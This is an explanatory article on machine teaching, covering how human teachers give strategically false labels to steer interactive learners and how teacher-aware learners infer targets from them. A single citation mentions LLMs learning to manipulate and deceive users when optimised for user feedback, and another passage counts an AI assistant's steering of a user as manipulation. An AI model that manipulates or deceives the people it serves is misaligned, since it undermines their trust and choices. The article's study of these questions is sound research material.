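# Learning from a teacher who chooses labels strategically

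## Truthful labels, strategic labels and the learner that receives them

Many computer systems learn by asking people questions. A film service asks whether a viewer liked a film, a search tool asks whether a document is relevant, and companies that train chatbots ask raters which of two replies is better. Most of these systems treat an answer as a report on the item that is right on average, with some random variation. But a person who understands that the answer will change what the system does next may call a poor item good to bring the system closer to what they want. Research on such answers draws on machine learning and cognitive science to study how someone who knows the right result should choose answers for a system that is still searching, and how the system should interpret those answers.

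### A word game

In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019), ten university students and researchers played a guessing game with a search system. In each round the player received one word from a list of twenty, and the system had fifteen questions to find it. Each question asked whether some word was relevant, and the player typed yes or no. Players were told to help the system find the word as fast as possible, with an extra cinema ticket for those who did so quickly.

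Suppose the target word is "cello" and the system asks whether "theatre" is related to it. The truthful answer is no, because the two have little to do with each other. But both belong to the arts, and if most of the other candidates are animals and minerals, a no will steer the system towards those, so an untrue yes is more helpful.

The player is the *teacher* and the system is the *learner*. The *query*, x, is the word the learner asks about. The *label*, y, is the teacher's answer, which in other settings may be a rating or a choice between two options. The *target*, θ, is what the teacher knows and the learner must infer. In this game it is a word, and elsewhere it is a preference, a classification rule, or a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes).

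The learner holds a probability for every possible target. Before the label arrives these probabilities are the *prior*, p(θ), and afterwards they are the *posterior*, p(θ | x, y). The *likelihood*, p(y | x, θ), connects them. It is the probability of the observed label under each possible target, and it is where the learner's picture of the teacher enters the calculation. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

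p(θ | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ)

A learner considers twenty candidate words, each with a prior of 5%. It assumes that a teacher whose target is "actor" says yes to "theatre" 70% of the time, that a teacher with one of four other arts words as the target ("cello" among them) says yes 20% of the time, and that a teacher with any of the remaining fifteen words says yes 2% of the time. After a yes, the probability of "actor" rises to 39% and that of "cello" to 11%, and the five arts words together go from 25% to 83%. After a no, "cello" falls to 4.4% and the five arts words to 19%. If the target is "cello", the truthful answer, no, therefore lowers the target's probability, while the false answer, yes, more than doubles it.

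Peltola and colleagues constructed a similar case, with ten options in a row and two peaks of relevance, one higher than the other. The learner first queries the sixth option, for which a truthful teacher would have a 6% chance of answering yes. A teacher who looks one step ahead still does best to answer yes, because that makes the learner more likely to query near the higher peak next.

A *truthful teacher* gives labels that depend only on the item and the target, with random noise. A *planning teacher* chooses each label for its effect on what the learner will believe or do next. A *literal learner* interprets every label as if it came from a truthful teacher, as in the calculation above, while a *teacher-aware learner* uses a likelihood built from a model of a planning teacher. Building such a model requires a form of *theory of mind*. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026)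 describes theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions to oneself and others, and treats it as essential for predicting behaviour.

### The standard assumption

A literal learner's likelihood for a whole series of labels is a plain product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ, θ) = p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

Each factor contains only one item, its label and the target. It leaves out the earlier questions, the learner's current state and the learner's next question. Statisticians describe such labels as independent draws from a fixed source. This assumption allows for errors, such as a random slip one time in five, but it rules out a teacher who says yes to "theatre" at the start of the game and no ten questions later because a yes would then do harm.

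Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, call this the passive user model. In their active user model, the person anticipates which item the system will offer next and chooses an answer accordingly. The passive model has practical advantages, since labels can arrive in any order, data from different days can be pooled, and the model takes little computation.

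The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings rests on the same assumption. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the setup. A rater compares two replies to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the rater prefers reply a to reply b as σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the reward function that the learner is trying to recover, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the prompt, the two replies and the reward function, and not on the rater's purposes.

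### Why labels look inconsistent or biased

Some of the variation is noise. A viewer gives a film four stars on Monday and three on Friday for no predictable reason, and these differences cancel out over many ratings.

Error is different because it is biased in one direction. Min and colleagues discuss raters who prefer longer replies whatever their quality, and raters who prefer replies that flatter or agree with the user. When their method flagged 100 comparisons in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic as suspect, human annotators judged 47 of them to be mislabelled. The 100 were not a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate in the whole dataset, but it confirms that such mistakes get into data in actual use. Short-sightedness is another error of this kind. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) points out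 that users may reward a reply whose bad effects appear only later.

A teacher may also give an untrue label to help the learner reach the target. Peltola and colleagues found that players scored higher with a system that allowed for planned answers, but they did not report how many answers were untrue, so it is unclear how often players steered the system. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) later measured these departures from the truth directly. Each of 21 participants saw a curve on a screen. A program that could not see the curve had to find its highest point by choosing positions and asking the participant for the height at each. Participants could report any height. On a scale from 0 (the true height) to 100 (the largest departure that the screen allowed), their reports were off by 19.7 on average. The program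 reached higher points, and reached them sooner, with these reports than with true heights.

This is early evidence from a favourable setting. Eighteen of the 21 participants had a background in computing, technology or engineering, and the screen displayed the program's current estimate of the curve. In a small pilot without that display, people were much worse at steering. The data also include other kinds of departure from truthful labelling. Two participants did worse than the program alone; one had not understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see how the system would behave. The reported heights alone would not show which participant had misunderstood and which had answered at random.

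Colella and colleagues give an everyday example of the same behaviour. A viewer who did not like the first *Hobbit* film may still mark it as liked, hoping for more Tolkien-style fantasy films.

Finally, a teacher may have goals that the learner, or the learner's owner, would reject. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sends specially designed emails to an adaptive spam filter to shift its threshold and get certain spam through. The attacker differs from a helpful teacher only in goal, since both choose each signal for its effect on the learner.

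Collecting more labels reduces only random noise. Suppose the learner asks one question n times, a truthful teacher would say yes with probability q, and error or strategy shifts that probability by b. As n grows, the observed share of yes answers approaches q + b. The random scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but b stays the same. With a yes rate of 20%, the standard error is 8 percentage points after 25 independent labels and 0.8 after 2,500. Asking more people helps when their mistakes cancel, but it won't remove a preference for long replies that most raters share.

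When a teacher plans its labels, extra labels can make the learner's beliefs worse. In the word game, the first yes to "theatre" raised "cello" from 5% to 11%. If the learner repeats the question, a second yes lowers "cello" to 6%, and a third lowers it to 2% and leaves "actor" at 91%. The literal learner has treated three steps in a plan as three independent reports. A competent planner would have stopped saying yes after the first, so its answer to the same question changes with the learner's state, and there is no single underlying rate to estimate by averaging.

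### Tools for modelling the learner and the teacher

A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, sees the reward for that option only, and tries to maximize its total reward. The options are called arms because the problem is named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. The difficulty is in dividing choices between arms that have given high rewards so far and arms the learner knows little about. In the word game, each word is an arm and a yes counts as a reward of 1. Peltola and colleagues also describe each word by a list of numbers that places similar words close together, so the learner can use an answer about one word to learn about similar words.

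*Thompson sampling* is a simple rule for choosing the next arm. The learner draws one possible target at random from its posterior and picks the arm that would be best if that target were correct. In the twenty-word example, the best word to ask about is the target itself. The learner's next question has an 83% chance of being about one of the five arts words after a yes, and a 19% chance after a no. A planning teacher has to anticipate such differences.

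In *active learning*, the learner also chooses its own queries, but usually to find an accurate rule rather than to collect reward along the way. One common method is to ask about the item whose label the learner is least able to predict.

The standard description of planning over several steps is the *Markov decision process*. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define it, the process consists of:

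- a set of states, which hold the information relevant to a decision
- a set of actions
- the probability of moving from one state to another after each action
- a reward for each move
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action, Q, is the expected total reward from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. Peltola and colleagues model the teacher's problem this way, with labels as the actions and the learner's behaviour determining how the state changes.

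People do not always pick the action with the highest value, so models of them often use *softmax* choice:

p(y) = exp(β · Q(y)) / Σ exp(β · Q(y′))

The sum runs over all the labels that the teacher could give. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the teacher picks the best one. At β = 0, every label is equally likely. If yes is worth one unit more than no, the teacher says yes 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. As β grows, the probability of the better label approaches 100%. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the values, since doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.

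*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the planning problem by inferring, from observed behaviour, the goal that would make the behaviour sensible, in the form of a reward function. Çelikok and colleagues stress that this problem has no settled answer until one also specifies how the person plans. For example, the yes to "theatre" suggests "actor" if the teacher is truthful. If the teacher is steering, the same yes implies that the target lies somewhere in the direction a yes would push the search, which fits "cello" well.

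### Classical machine teaching

In the older theory of machine teaching, the teacher selects the examples, and the target rule determines their labels. Goldman and Kearns (1992) study a helpful teacher of this kind in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. A teaching sequence is a set of labelled examples that only one rule in the class fits. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the number of examples in the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that is hardest to teach. Recent theory, such as *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024), still includes correct labels in the definition.

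A teacher who chooses the examples can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that must locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Every point below the cut-off has one label and every point above it has the other. The learner needs about 1,000 points if they arrive at random, and about 10 if it actively chooses each query to halve the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two points, one just on each side of it, whatever the required precision.

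In the word game, the learner picks the item and the teacher controls only the label. A teacher bound to the truth would have no decisions to make, so the teacher has room to teach only if allowed to give labels that do not fit the item. Peltola and colleagues show that when the number of questions is limited, a teacher who always stays consistent with the truth can do worse than one who does not.

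Some classical work also allows false labels. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an "honest" teacher from a "lying" one, who may attach any label to any item, and give an example in which the lesson succeeds because the teacher lies. The learner fits a line through the origin by ridge regression, a method that shrinks the estimated slope towards zero. The true slope is 1. Shown the point x = 1 with its correct label 1, a learner with a shrinkage setting of 1 estimates a slope of ½. Shown the same point with the label 2, it estimates a slope of 1. The false label corrects in advance for a known tendency of the learner, as does the yes to "theatre".

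Goldman and Kearns required that a lesson work for every learner whose conclusions fit the examples, because if teacher and learner could agree on a code, the examples might simply spell out the name of the target and the theory would measure nothing. This requirement can force the teacher to show many examples. For instance, a class might contain one rule that accepts every item and, for each item, another rule that accepts everything except that item. To teach the first rule to an arbitrary learner, the teacher must show every item. A learner that expected an efficient teacher could infer the first rule from a single accepted item, because a teacher with any other rule in mind would have started with the item that rule rejects.

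The danger that the teacher and learner will use a code is greater when the teacher can choose labels freely. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 words, so a teacher and learner who had agreed on a code could identify the word in the twenty-word game in five questions, whatever the questions were. Peltola and colleagues avoid this by having the teacher plan its labels for a literal learner, who takes yes and no at face value. Each label must then be useful under its ordinary meaning, and a teacher-aware learner can reason about the plan without agreeing on a code beforehand.

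## How a teacher plans its labels

To choose between yes and no, a planning teacher has to predict what the learner will do after each answer. Peltola and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process in which the teacher makes the decisions and a literal learner is the environment that responds to them.

### The teaching decision process

The state consists of every query and label so far in the session, ending with the query the teacher must now answer. The actions are the possible labels, so in the word game the teacher has only two actions at each turn, however many words the learner might ask about.

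The state changes in two steps. First, the learner adds the new label to its data and updates its beliefs; the same data always give the same posterior. Then it picks its next query. The teacher can predict this query exactly if the learner always asks about the item it is least sure of, but can only know how likely each query is if the learner uses Thompson sampling.

The reward expresses what the teacher wants. For a classifier it may be the accuracy of the learner's predictions, or the distance between the learner's estimate of θ and the true θ. For a bandit learner, Peltola and colleagues score each query by how good the item is under the true target, so the teacher does well when the learner asks about good items. This reward doesn't depend directly on whether the labels are true, so a false label lowers the teacher's reward only if it makes the learner do worse later.

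A teaching policy, π, gives the probability of each label in each state. Its value over the next T queries is the expected sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by γ:

V(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T]

T is the planning horizon, and the best policy is the one with the highest value. To calculate it, the teacher must know the target, the history, and how the learner updates its beliefs and picks its queries.

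### Looking one step ahead

The simplest planner considers only the learner's next query. If h is the history and y a possible label, the value of the label is

Q(h, y) = Σₖ p(k | h, y) · r(k)

Here p(k | h, y) is the probability that the learner asks about item k next, and r(k) is how good item k is under the target. No label can undo the query the learner has just made, so that item drops out of the comparison, and the teacher chooses between the two labels based on the questions likely to follow each one.

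In the twenty-word example, suppose the target is "cello" and the teacher values the learner's next question at 1 if it is about "cello" and at 0 otherwise. The learner uses Thompson sampling, so it asks about each word with probability equal to that word's posterior probability. Answering yes to "theatre" therefore has an expected value of 0.111, and answering no has an expected value of 0.044. A teacher that follows the softmax rule with β = 20 says yes 79% of the time. At β = 1 it says yes only 52% of the time, because the gap between the two values is small.

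If the learner then asks about "theatre" again, the best label is "no", which would raise the probability of "cello" to 14%. A second "yes" would lower it. This is why the state has to include the history.

### Why yes is the best label for arm 6

The ten-option case from the previous section shows the same calculation with a learner that generalises from one item to its neighbours. The ten arms are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, with the lower peak of relevance at 0.2 and the higher one at 0.8. With Peltola and colleagues' weights, a truthful teacher would say yes about 62% of the time at the lower peak and about 92% at the higher one. Arm 6, the learner's first query, is between the peaks at 0.56, where a truthful teacher would say yes 6% of the time.

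Yes is still the best label for a one-step planner because of how the learner describes the arms. The learner describes each arm with three numbers and estimates a weight for each: a constant that is the same for all arms, the arm's closeness to 0.2, and its closeness to 0.8. Arm 6 is nearer to 0.8 than to 0.2, so a yes raises the weight on closeness to 0.8 more than the weight on closeness to 0.2. It also raises the weight on the constant, but this lifts every arm equally and doesn't change which one looks best. The learner therefore becomes more likely to query near the higher peak. A no would be accurate about arm 6, but it would make the learner less likely to query near that peak, because the learner would also apply it to the good arms around 0.8.

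The false yes makes the learner overestimate arm 6 itself. This does little harm if the next query lands near the higher peak and gets a yes, because the learner then has a better region to search.

### A classifier that asks about the wrong points

In a second constructed example, the learner's goal is an accurate rule. It uses logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between two classes and gives each point a probability of belonging to one of them, based on the point's position relative to the boundary. The learner chooses queries by *uncertainty sampling*, which means it requests the label of the point whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

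The learner starts with two labelled points, one from each of two large clusters in the middle of the data, and may ask for the labels of ten of the 60 others. With uncertainty sampling, it asks about points close to its current boundary. If that boundary is badly placed, the learner can keep choosing points that do little to correct it, and in this example it has a poor rule after its ten queries.

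The teacher knows the labels of all the points and plans all ten answers together. Its only reward is the learner's accuracy at the end. It switches some of the labels, and each switch moves the learner's boundary, which changes the points the learner is uncertain about and therefore asks about. The points the learner collects this way represent the data better, and its final boundary is more accurate even though some of the training labels are wrong. The teacher also has to account for the harm the false labels do, because they are still in the data when the learner fits that boundary. With two labels and ten queries there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers, few enough for a computer to check them all.

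Peltola and colleagues deliberately chose an arrangement of points on which uncertainty sampling fails, but it usually does better. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (Yang and Loog, 2016) compared query rules on three synthetic and 44 real datasets and found that uncertainty sampling performed exceptionally well overall, though picking points at random was often not much worse than the individual active methods.

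An experiment on real data gives better evidence that such a teacher can help. Peltola and colleagues used a dataset of 4,898 white wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score, and had the classifier separate higher-scoring from lower-scoring wines. The learner again started with two labelled examples and used uncertainty sampling, now on a pool of 2,000 wines. The teacher looked one step ahead. The remaining wines, whose labels the teacher did not know, served as the test set. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the taught learner needed about 20 labels to come close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole pool. It did markedly better than the same learner without a teacher.

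This early result shows how much a well-informed teacher can do through labels alone when the learner picks the items. It doesn't mean that 20 labels can replace 2,000, because the teacher knew the labels of all 2,000 wines, so somebody had already labeled them.

### Simulations with the word-search learner

The main simulations in the 2019 paper used the word-search task with artificial teachers. Peltola and colleagues randomly chose 10,000 words from a set that a program had converted into word vectors (lists of numbers) using a large body of news text. They shortened each vector from 300 numbers to 10. In each of 100 runs, they drew 100 words as arms and made one the target. The learner used Thompson sampling for 30 steps, and every teacher within a run started from the same random first query.

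The simulated truthful teacher said yes with a probability that depended on the word's similarity to the target. Under the chosen settings, this probability was 98% for the target, 50% for a word with similarity 0.5, and 2% for an unrelated word (similarity 0). The planning teacher looked one step ahead with β = 20.

A literal learner collected markedly more reward with the planning teacher than with the truthful one. It also ranked the words better by their true relevance, measured by how often it put a random pair of words in the right order. The second gain is more surprising because the planning teacher was not rewarded for a correct ranking and was free to give false labels. Peltola and colleagues plot both gains as curves with 95% confidence intervals, but their text gives no percentage for either. Performance rose further when the learner had a model of the planning teacher.

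The pattern held on two other datasets, the wines and a collection of 340 leaves described by shape and texture, and when the learner had 500 words to choose from instead of 100. The result depended more on how reliably the teacher chose the better label. If one label is worth 0.1 more than the other, the softmax rule picks it 88% of the time at β = 20, 73% at β = 10 and 62% at β = 5. Learning was clearly worse in runs with β = 5. A teacher who often picks the worse label misleads the learner, and a literal learner cannot tell whether the teacher chose a label by mistake or on purpose.

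Peltola and colleagues found that teachers who looked two to four steps ahead did better than teachers who looked one step ahead, especially at three or four steps. They compared them only with learners that had a matching model of the teacher, so the result does not show how much a literal learner gains from a longer plan.

### When false labels help

A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS wrote that the paper by Peltola and colleagues did not discuss the important question of why, and under what conditions, false labels help. The examples above, together with other work, answer this fairly well for teachers who use labels to steer the learner's queries.

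The learner has to generalise from one item to others. A yes to "theatre" helps the search for "cello" only because the learner also takes it as evidence about other arts words. Another reviewer went further, arguing that if the arms were independent, no strategy of giving wrong labels could help. This is true of a false yes to a poor arm, which would only make the learner return to that arm, but not of a false no.

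A teacher can exaggerate the difference between two items even when the learner does not generalise between them. Suppose there are two independent arms, with 90% and 80% chances of a truthful yes. The learner starts with uniform beliefs about each arm, uses Thompson sampling, and first asks about the 80% arm. A yes, which is usually the truthful answer, gives the learner a one-in-three chance of asking about the better arm next, while a no gives it a two-in-three chance. The paper includes an example with the same structure, in which the best policy is always to say yes to the better arm and no to the other, even if the other is also quite good. Generalisation is necessary for the kind of false label in the "theatre" and arm 6 examples, where a poor item serves as a stepping stone.

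Whether a false label helps also depends on how many queries are left. Given enough truthful labels, a learner that keeps exploring will find the target without help, and every false label is an error that later labels have to outweigh. With few queries left, the learner may never reach the good items unless something sends it there early. In an example from Colella and colleagues' curve-searching task, a true answer to the third query leads the program to estimate that the top is near a lower peak, while an overstated height sends it to an unexplored region on the left. Their participants had only five or ten queries per curve. The scores also suggest that moderate distortion worked best, as one would expect if a very large false value damages the program's estimate of the curve more than it helps the search.

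Steering helps more when the learner's own queries are poor. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, asked when active queries beat random ones for logistic regression. In one earlier study, uncertainty sampling needed a fifth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same error rate, but on other datasets it did worse than random sampling. Mussmann and Liang link the size of the advantage to the error rate the classifier can reach. When errors are rare, random sampling wastes many labels on points the classifier already predicts with confidence, so choosing queries helps. A teacher has least to add in such cases and most to add where the learner's rule leads it to uninformative points, as in the flipped-label example.

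In another simulation, Peltola and colleagues made truthful labels more helpful by raising the probability of a yes, from 2% to 12% for an unrelated word and from 50% to 73% for a word with a similarity of 0.5. A learner that hears yes more often learns sooner which region is promising, so the planning teacher's advantage with a literal learner shrank. The first setting, in which a truthful teacher says no to most words, therefore favoured planned labels. Many real searches resemble it, such as a search for the one relevant document in a large archive, but a film service that mostly suggests films its viewers like is closer to the second setting.

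False labels can also help a teacher without influencing the learner's queries. In *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a teacher that takes inputs at random and constructs a label for each to suit the learner's current state. They proved that such a teacher can achieve "exponential teachability", meaning that the learner's distance from the target can shrink by a constant factor with each step. The false label in the previous section's ridge regression example also helps the teacher in this way, even if the learner doesn't choose the next input.

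### What planning costs

How far ahead a teacher has to look depends on what it controls. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (2020) considers a learner that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every experience. The most powerful teacher in this analysis can invent any experience, including the state in which it takes place. It needs exactly one step per state and can go through the states it has not yet taught. A teacher that controls only the labels cannot do this, because the ideal label for an item is of no use until the learner asks about that item.

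An exact plan quickly becomes too large for such a teacher to compute. With K possible queries and a horizon of T steps, Peltola and colleagues count Kᵀ possible paths for each label when the learner chooses its queries partly at random. With 100 words, that is 100 paths for a one-step plan and 100 million for a four-step plan. The teacher also needs the probability of every next query. A learner using Thompson sampling draws a query without computing these probabilities, so the teacher has to estimate them by simulating many draws.

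For their longer plans, Peltola and colleagues replaced the many possible next words with a single "virtual arm", an average of the words' descriptions weighted by how likely each word is to come next. The paths then branch only on the yes or no labels, so a plan of T steps has 2ᵀ⁻¹ paths for each initial label, or eight for a four-step plan. The method is exact when the learner's next query is certain, but otherwise the average may not match any word the learner could query. For example, if the learner is equally likely to query "cello" and "zebra", the plan treats it as querying something halfway between them. The number of paths also doubles with each extra step, so a plan for all 30 queries would have more than 500 million paths for each initial label.

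In most of the 2019 experiments, the teacher planned only one step ahead. Peltola and colleagues chose this partly because longer plans take more computation, and partly because they did not expect people to predict a system's behaviour many steps ahead. For longer plans they suggested tree search, which examines promising sequences of labels more deeply than others. This search is easier for a teacher because it knows the target and can start from a sensible first guess at the plan.

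*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) uses a learned approximation to plan for a teacher who trains a learner by giving it rewards. The decision process is similar. The state includes the learner's current value estimates, the teacher may choose any number as the reward, and each step carries a penalty of 1 until the learner behaves as the teacher wants. Because the possible rewards are continuous, the teacher cannot list them all, so the paper uses deep reinforcement learning to find a good policy.

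*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies a teacher who chooses both the environments in which a learner sees examples and the questions about them, so that the learner acquires a reward function that still works when the environment changes. The paper aims to reduce the learner's errors while keeping the numbers of environments and examples low, and it describes this as a difficult optimisation problem, as is typical of machine teaching.

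### Learners whose way of learning changes

All the planning so far takes the learner's method as fixed, so the teacher works around any flaws in it. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) considers a learner that sometimes misjudges whether an example fits a rule. A naive learner may discard the correct rule after one such mistake, so a more prudent one picks the rule that seems to fit the most examples. The teacher knows which mistakes the learner makes and, without correcting them, looks for a small set of examples that will probably lead the learner to the right rule or one close to it.

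Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023), in *Teaching to Learn*, ask what changes if the teacher can also improve the learner's method. They give the learner an internal state, made up of its learning algorithm and its preferences among possible conclusions. They measure manipulation as the distance between the conclusion the learner reaches with the teacher and the one it would have reached alone from the complete data. They prove that if a learner's internal state would lead it to the wrong conclusion, and teaching never corrects that state, the teacher must either manipulate the learner or accept a suboptimal outcome. This result covers the false labels of Peltola and colleagues. Even a helpful yes to "theatre" counts as manipulation, because the measure does not depend on the teacher's motives.

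Their main experiment simulated a person building a statistical model with the help of an AI assistant, which acted as the teacher. The data contained 10 independent variables and 15 that largely duplicated one another. A good model would include all 10 independent variables and only one of the duplicates, but a user who does not understand duplication accepts too many. The assistant could either show the user no more than one duplicate or explain duplication. An explanation carried a larger penalty than a suggestion and succeeded half the time. The final model lost one point for each missing independent variable or extra duplicate.

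When only performance on the current dataset counted, the assistant did best by never explaining anything. But on ten new datasets without the assistant, simulated users who had understood the concept lost an average of 2.18 points, compared with 12.34 for those who hadn't. When Çelikok and colleagues weighted present and future performance equally in the assistant's goal, the assistant that could explain had the lowest total cost. The simulated users' behavior matched the assistant's model of them exactly, so the experiment does not test whether real people would learn from the explanations.

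Planning is also harder in this setting because the assistant cannot observe whether the user understands. It must estimate this from which suggestions the user accepts or rejects, then simulate possible continuations to choose its next action. Because this method is approximate, the assistant still explained several times in the experiment where explaining was never worthwhile.

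## How a learner infers the target from planned labels

A teacher-aware learner applies Bayes' rule as a literal learner does, but its likelihood for each possible target is the probability that a planning teacher with that target would give the observed label. Peltola and colleagues treat this inference as inverse reinforcement learning, with the labels as the planner's actions.

### From a plan to a likelihood

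When a label arrives, the learner goes through four steps:

1. It simulates a literal learner with the same history and works out what that learner would ask next after each possible label.
2. It takes one candidate target and scores those next queries by how good they would be if the candidate were correct. This gives the value of each label to a teacher with that target in mind.
3. It turns the values into probabilities with the softmax rule.
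4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other candidate, multiplies each result by the prior, and rescales.

The likelihood in step 3 is

p(y | h, θ) = exp(β · Q(h, y; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(h, y′; θ))

Here h is the history up to and including the current query, and the sum is over all possible labels y′. Q(h, y; θ) is the value, for a teacher whose target is θ, of giving label y now and the best labels afterwards.

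The table applies this to the twenty-word example and its one-step teacher, after one yes to "theatre".

| Target | Value of yes | Value of no | Chance of yes at β = 20 | Literal posterior | Teacher-aware posterior, β = 20 | Teacher-aware posterior, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "actor" | 0.389 | 0.016 | 99.9% | 39% | 12% | 19% |
| "cello" (and each of the three other arts words) | 0.111 | 0.044 | 79% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
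| each of the fifteen remaining words | 0.011 | 0.054 | 30% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The literal learner gives "actor" a much higher probability than "cello". The teacher-aware learner gives them nearly equal probabilities, because a planning teacher would probably say yes for either. At β = 100, the five arts words share 96% of the probability. At β = 20, the teacher is so unreliable that it would often say yes for an animal or a mineral too, so the arts words share only 48%, and "cello" gets slightly less probability than the literal learner gives it. Modelling the teacher's plan therefore does not always make a learner more confident.

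The order of the labels matters to a learner who knows that the teacher plans them. Suppose the learner asks about "theatre" twice and gets one yes and one no. For a literal learner, "cello" has a probability of 14%, whichever answer came first. For a teacher-aware learner with β = 100, a yes followed by a no raises "cello" to 24% and almost rules out "actor", since a teacher with "actor" in mind would have said yes again. If the no came first, the probability of "cello" is only 0.4%, since a teacher with "cello" in mind would have started with yes.

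The learner has to keep two sets of beliefs for this calculation. It uses its own beliefs to choose its next query. It also tracks the beliefs of the simulated literal learner, because the teacher is planning for that learner.

### Why the current item drops out

For a teacher who looks one step ahead, the likelihood becomes

p(y | h, θ) ∝ exp(β · Σₖ p(k | h, y) · r(k; θ))

where r(k; θ) is how good item k is if θ is the target. The goodness of the item the learner has just asked about, r(c; θ), does not appear. If the teacher counted it, it would add the same amount to the value of every label. The factor exp(β · r(c; θ)) would then appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and would cancel.

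An item matters only because of what a literal learner would do with its label, which includes the chance that the learner asks about the same item again. A planned yes to "theatre" is therefore not direct evidence that "theatre" is relevant.

With only two labels, the likelihood of a yes is

p(yes | h, θ) = σ(β · [r̄(yes) − r̄(no)])

where r̄(yes) and r̄(no) are the average goodness of the next query after each answer. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model for comparing two chatbot replies. If the literal learner's next query is certain, the teacher's label amounts to a choice between two items, the one it would ask about after a yes and the one it would ask about after a no. Neither has to be the item in the question.

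In Peltola and colleagues' simulations, the literal learner fits a logistic regression to the features of the item it asked about, which are the numbers that describe that item. The one-step teacher-aware learner also fits a logistic regression, but its input is β times the difference between the next item's average features after a yes and after a no.

The weight on the constant feature sets how often a truthful teacher says yes overall. This feature cancels in the difference between two averages, so a learner can infer nothing about its weight from one-step planned labels. The learner can tell which items are better than others, but not whether any of them is good.

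### Two options and one label

A smaller example shows how valuable a single label can be. Suppose there are two options and two hypotheses about their rewards. Under hypothesis A, option 1 has a reward of 0.6 and option 2 has a reward of 0.4. Under hypothesis B, the rewards are swapped. When asked about an option, a truthful teacher says yes with probability equal to its reward. The learner starts with equal belief in both hypotheses, asks about option 1, and gets a yes.

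A literal learner now gives A a probability of 0.60, because a truthful teacher says yes 60% of the time under A and 40% of the time under B.

A teacher-aware learner first works out what the teacher expects to happen next. Suppose the teacher expects the learner to choose each option with a probability equal to the literal posterior for the hypothesis that favours it. After a yes, the learner would choose option 1 with probability 0.6 and option 2 with probability 0.4. After a no, these probabilities would be reversed. If A is true, the values of the two labels are:

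- yes: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52
- no: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

If B is true, yes is worth 0.48 and no is worth 0.52. With β = 20, a teacher says yes 69% of the time under A and 31% of the time under B, so a learner who hears yes believes A with probability 0.69. With β = 100, that probability rises to 0.98.

To become that confident, a literal learner would need about ten more answers for A than against it. Truthful answers are right only 60% of the time here, so this would take about 50 questions on average.

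The gain depends on β because the two labels differ in value by only 0.04. At β = 10, the teacher-aware learner ends up at 0.60, the same as the literal learner, and at lower values it learns less from the "yes" label than the literal learner does. The 0.98 is justified only if the teacher plans, and does so very reliably.

### Learning about an option without asking about it

In the example above, the hypotheses link the two options, so even a literal learner can learn about one by asking about the other. A teacher-aware learner can do this even when the options are unrelated.

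Suppose each option independently has a success rate of either 0.6 or 0.4, with all four combinations equally likely. The learner asks about option 1 and gets a yes. A literal learner raises the probability that option 1 has the higher rate from 50% to 60% and leaves option 2 at 50%, because the answer was only about option 1.

The teacher assumes that the learner takes labels literally and uses Thompson sampling. Such a learner would ask about option 1 next with probability 0.55 after a yes and 0.45 after a no. If option 1 has the higher reward, a yes is worth 0.51 and a no is worth 0.49. These values are reversed if option 2 has the higher reward, and the label makes no difference if the rewards are equal. With β = 100, the teacher says yes 88% of the time when option 1 is better, 12% when option 2 is better, and 50% when they are equal. After a yes, the teacher-aware learner's probability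 of a 0.6 reward therefore rises to 69% for option 1 and falls to 31% for option 2, even though it hasn't asked about option 2.

This works because the teacher's label depends on a comparison of the options. A teacher who wanted the learner to move to option 2 would have said no, so a yes suggests that option 2 is not worth moving to. Peltola and colleagues point out that as β grows without limit, a single label on either of two independent arms identifies the better one, while a literal learner has to ask about both several times. The label shows only which arm is better, so in the example the learner still cannot tell whether two equal options both pay 0.6 or both pay 0.4.

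### The 2019 simulations

In their word-search simulations, Peltola and colleagues also paired the one-step planning teacher with a learner that used the one-step likelihood. This pair collected markedly more reward than the same teacher with a literal learner. The teacher-aware learner also identified the relevant words sooner and ranked the words better after the 30 questions.

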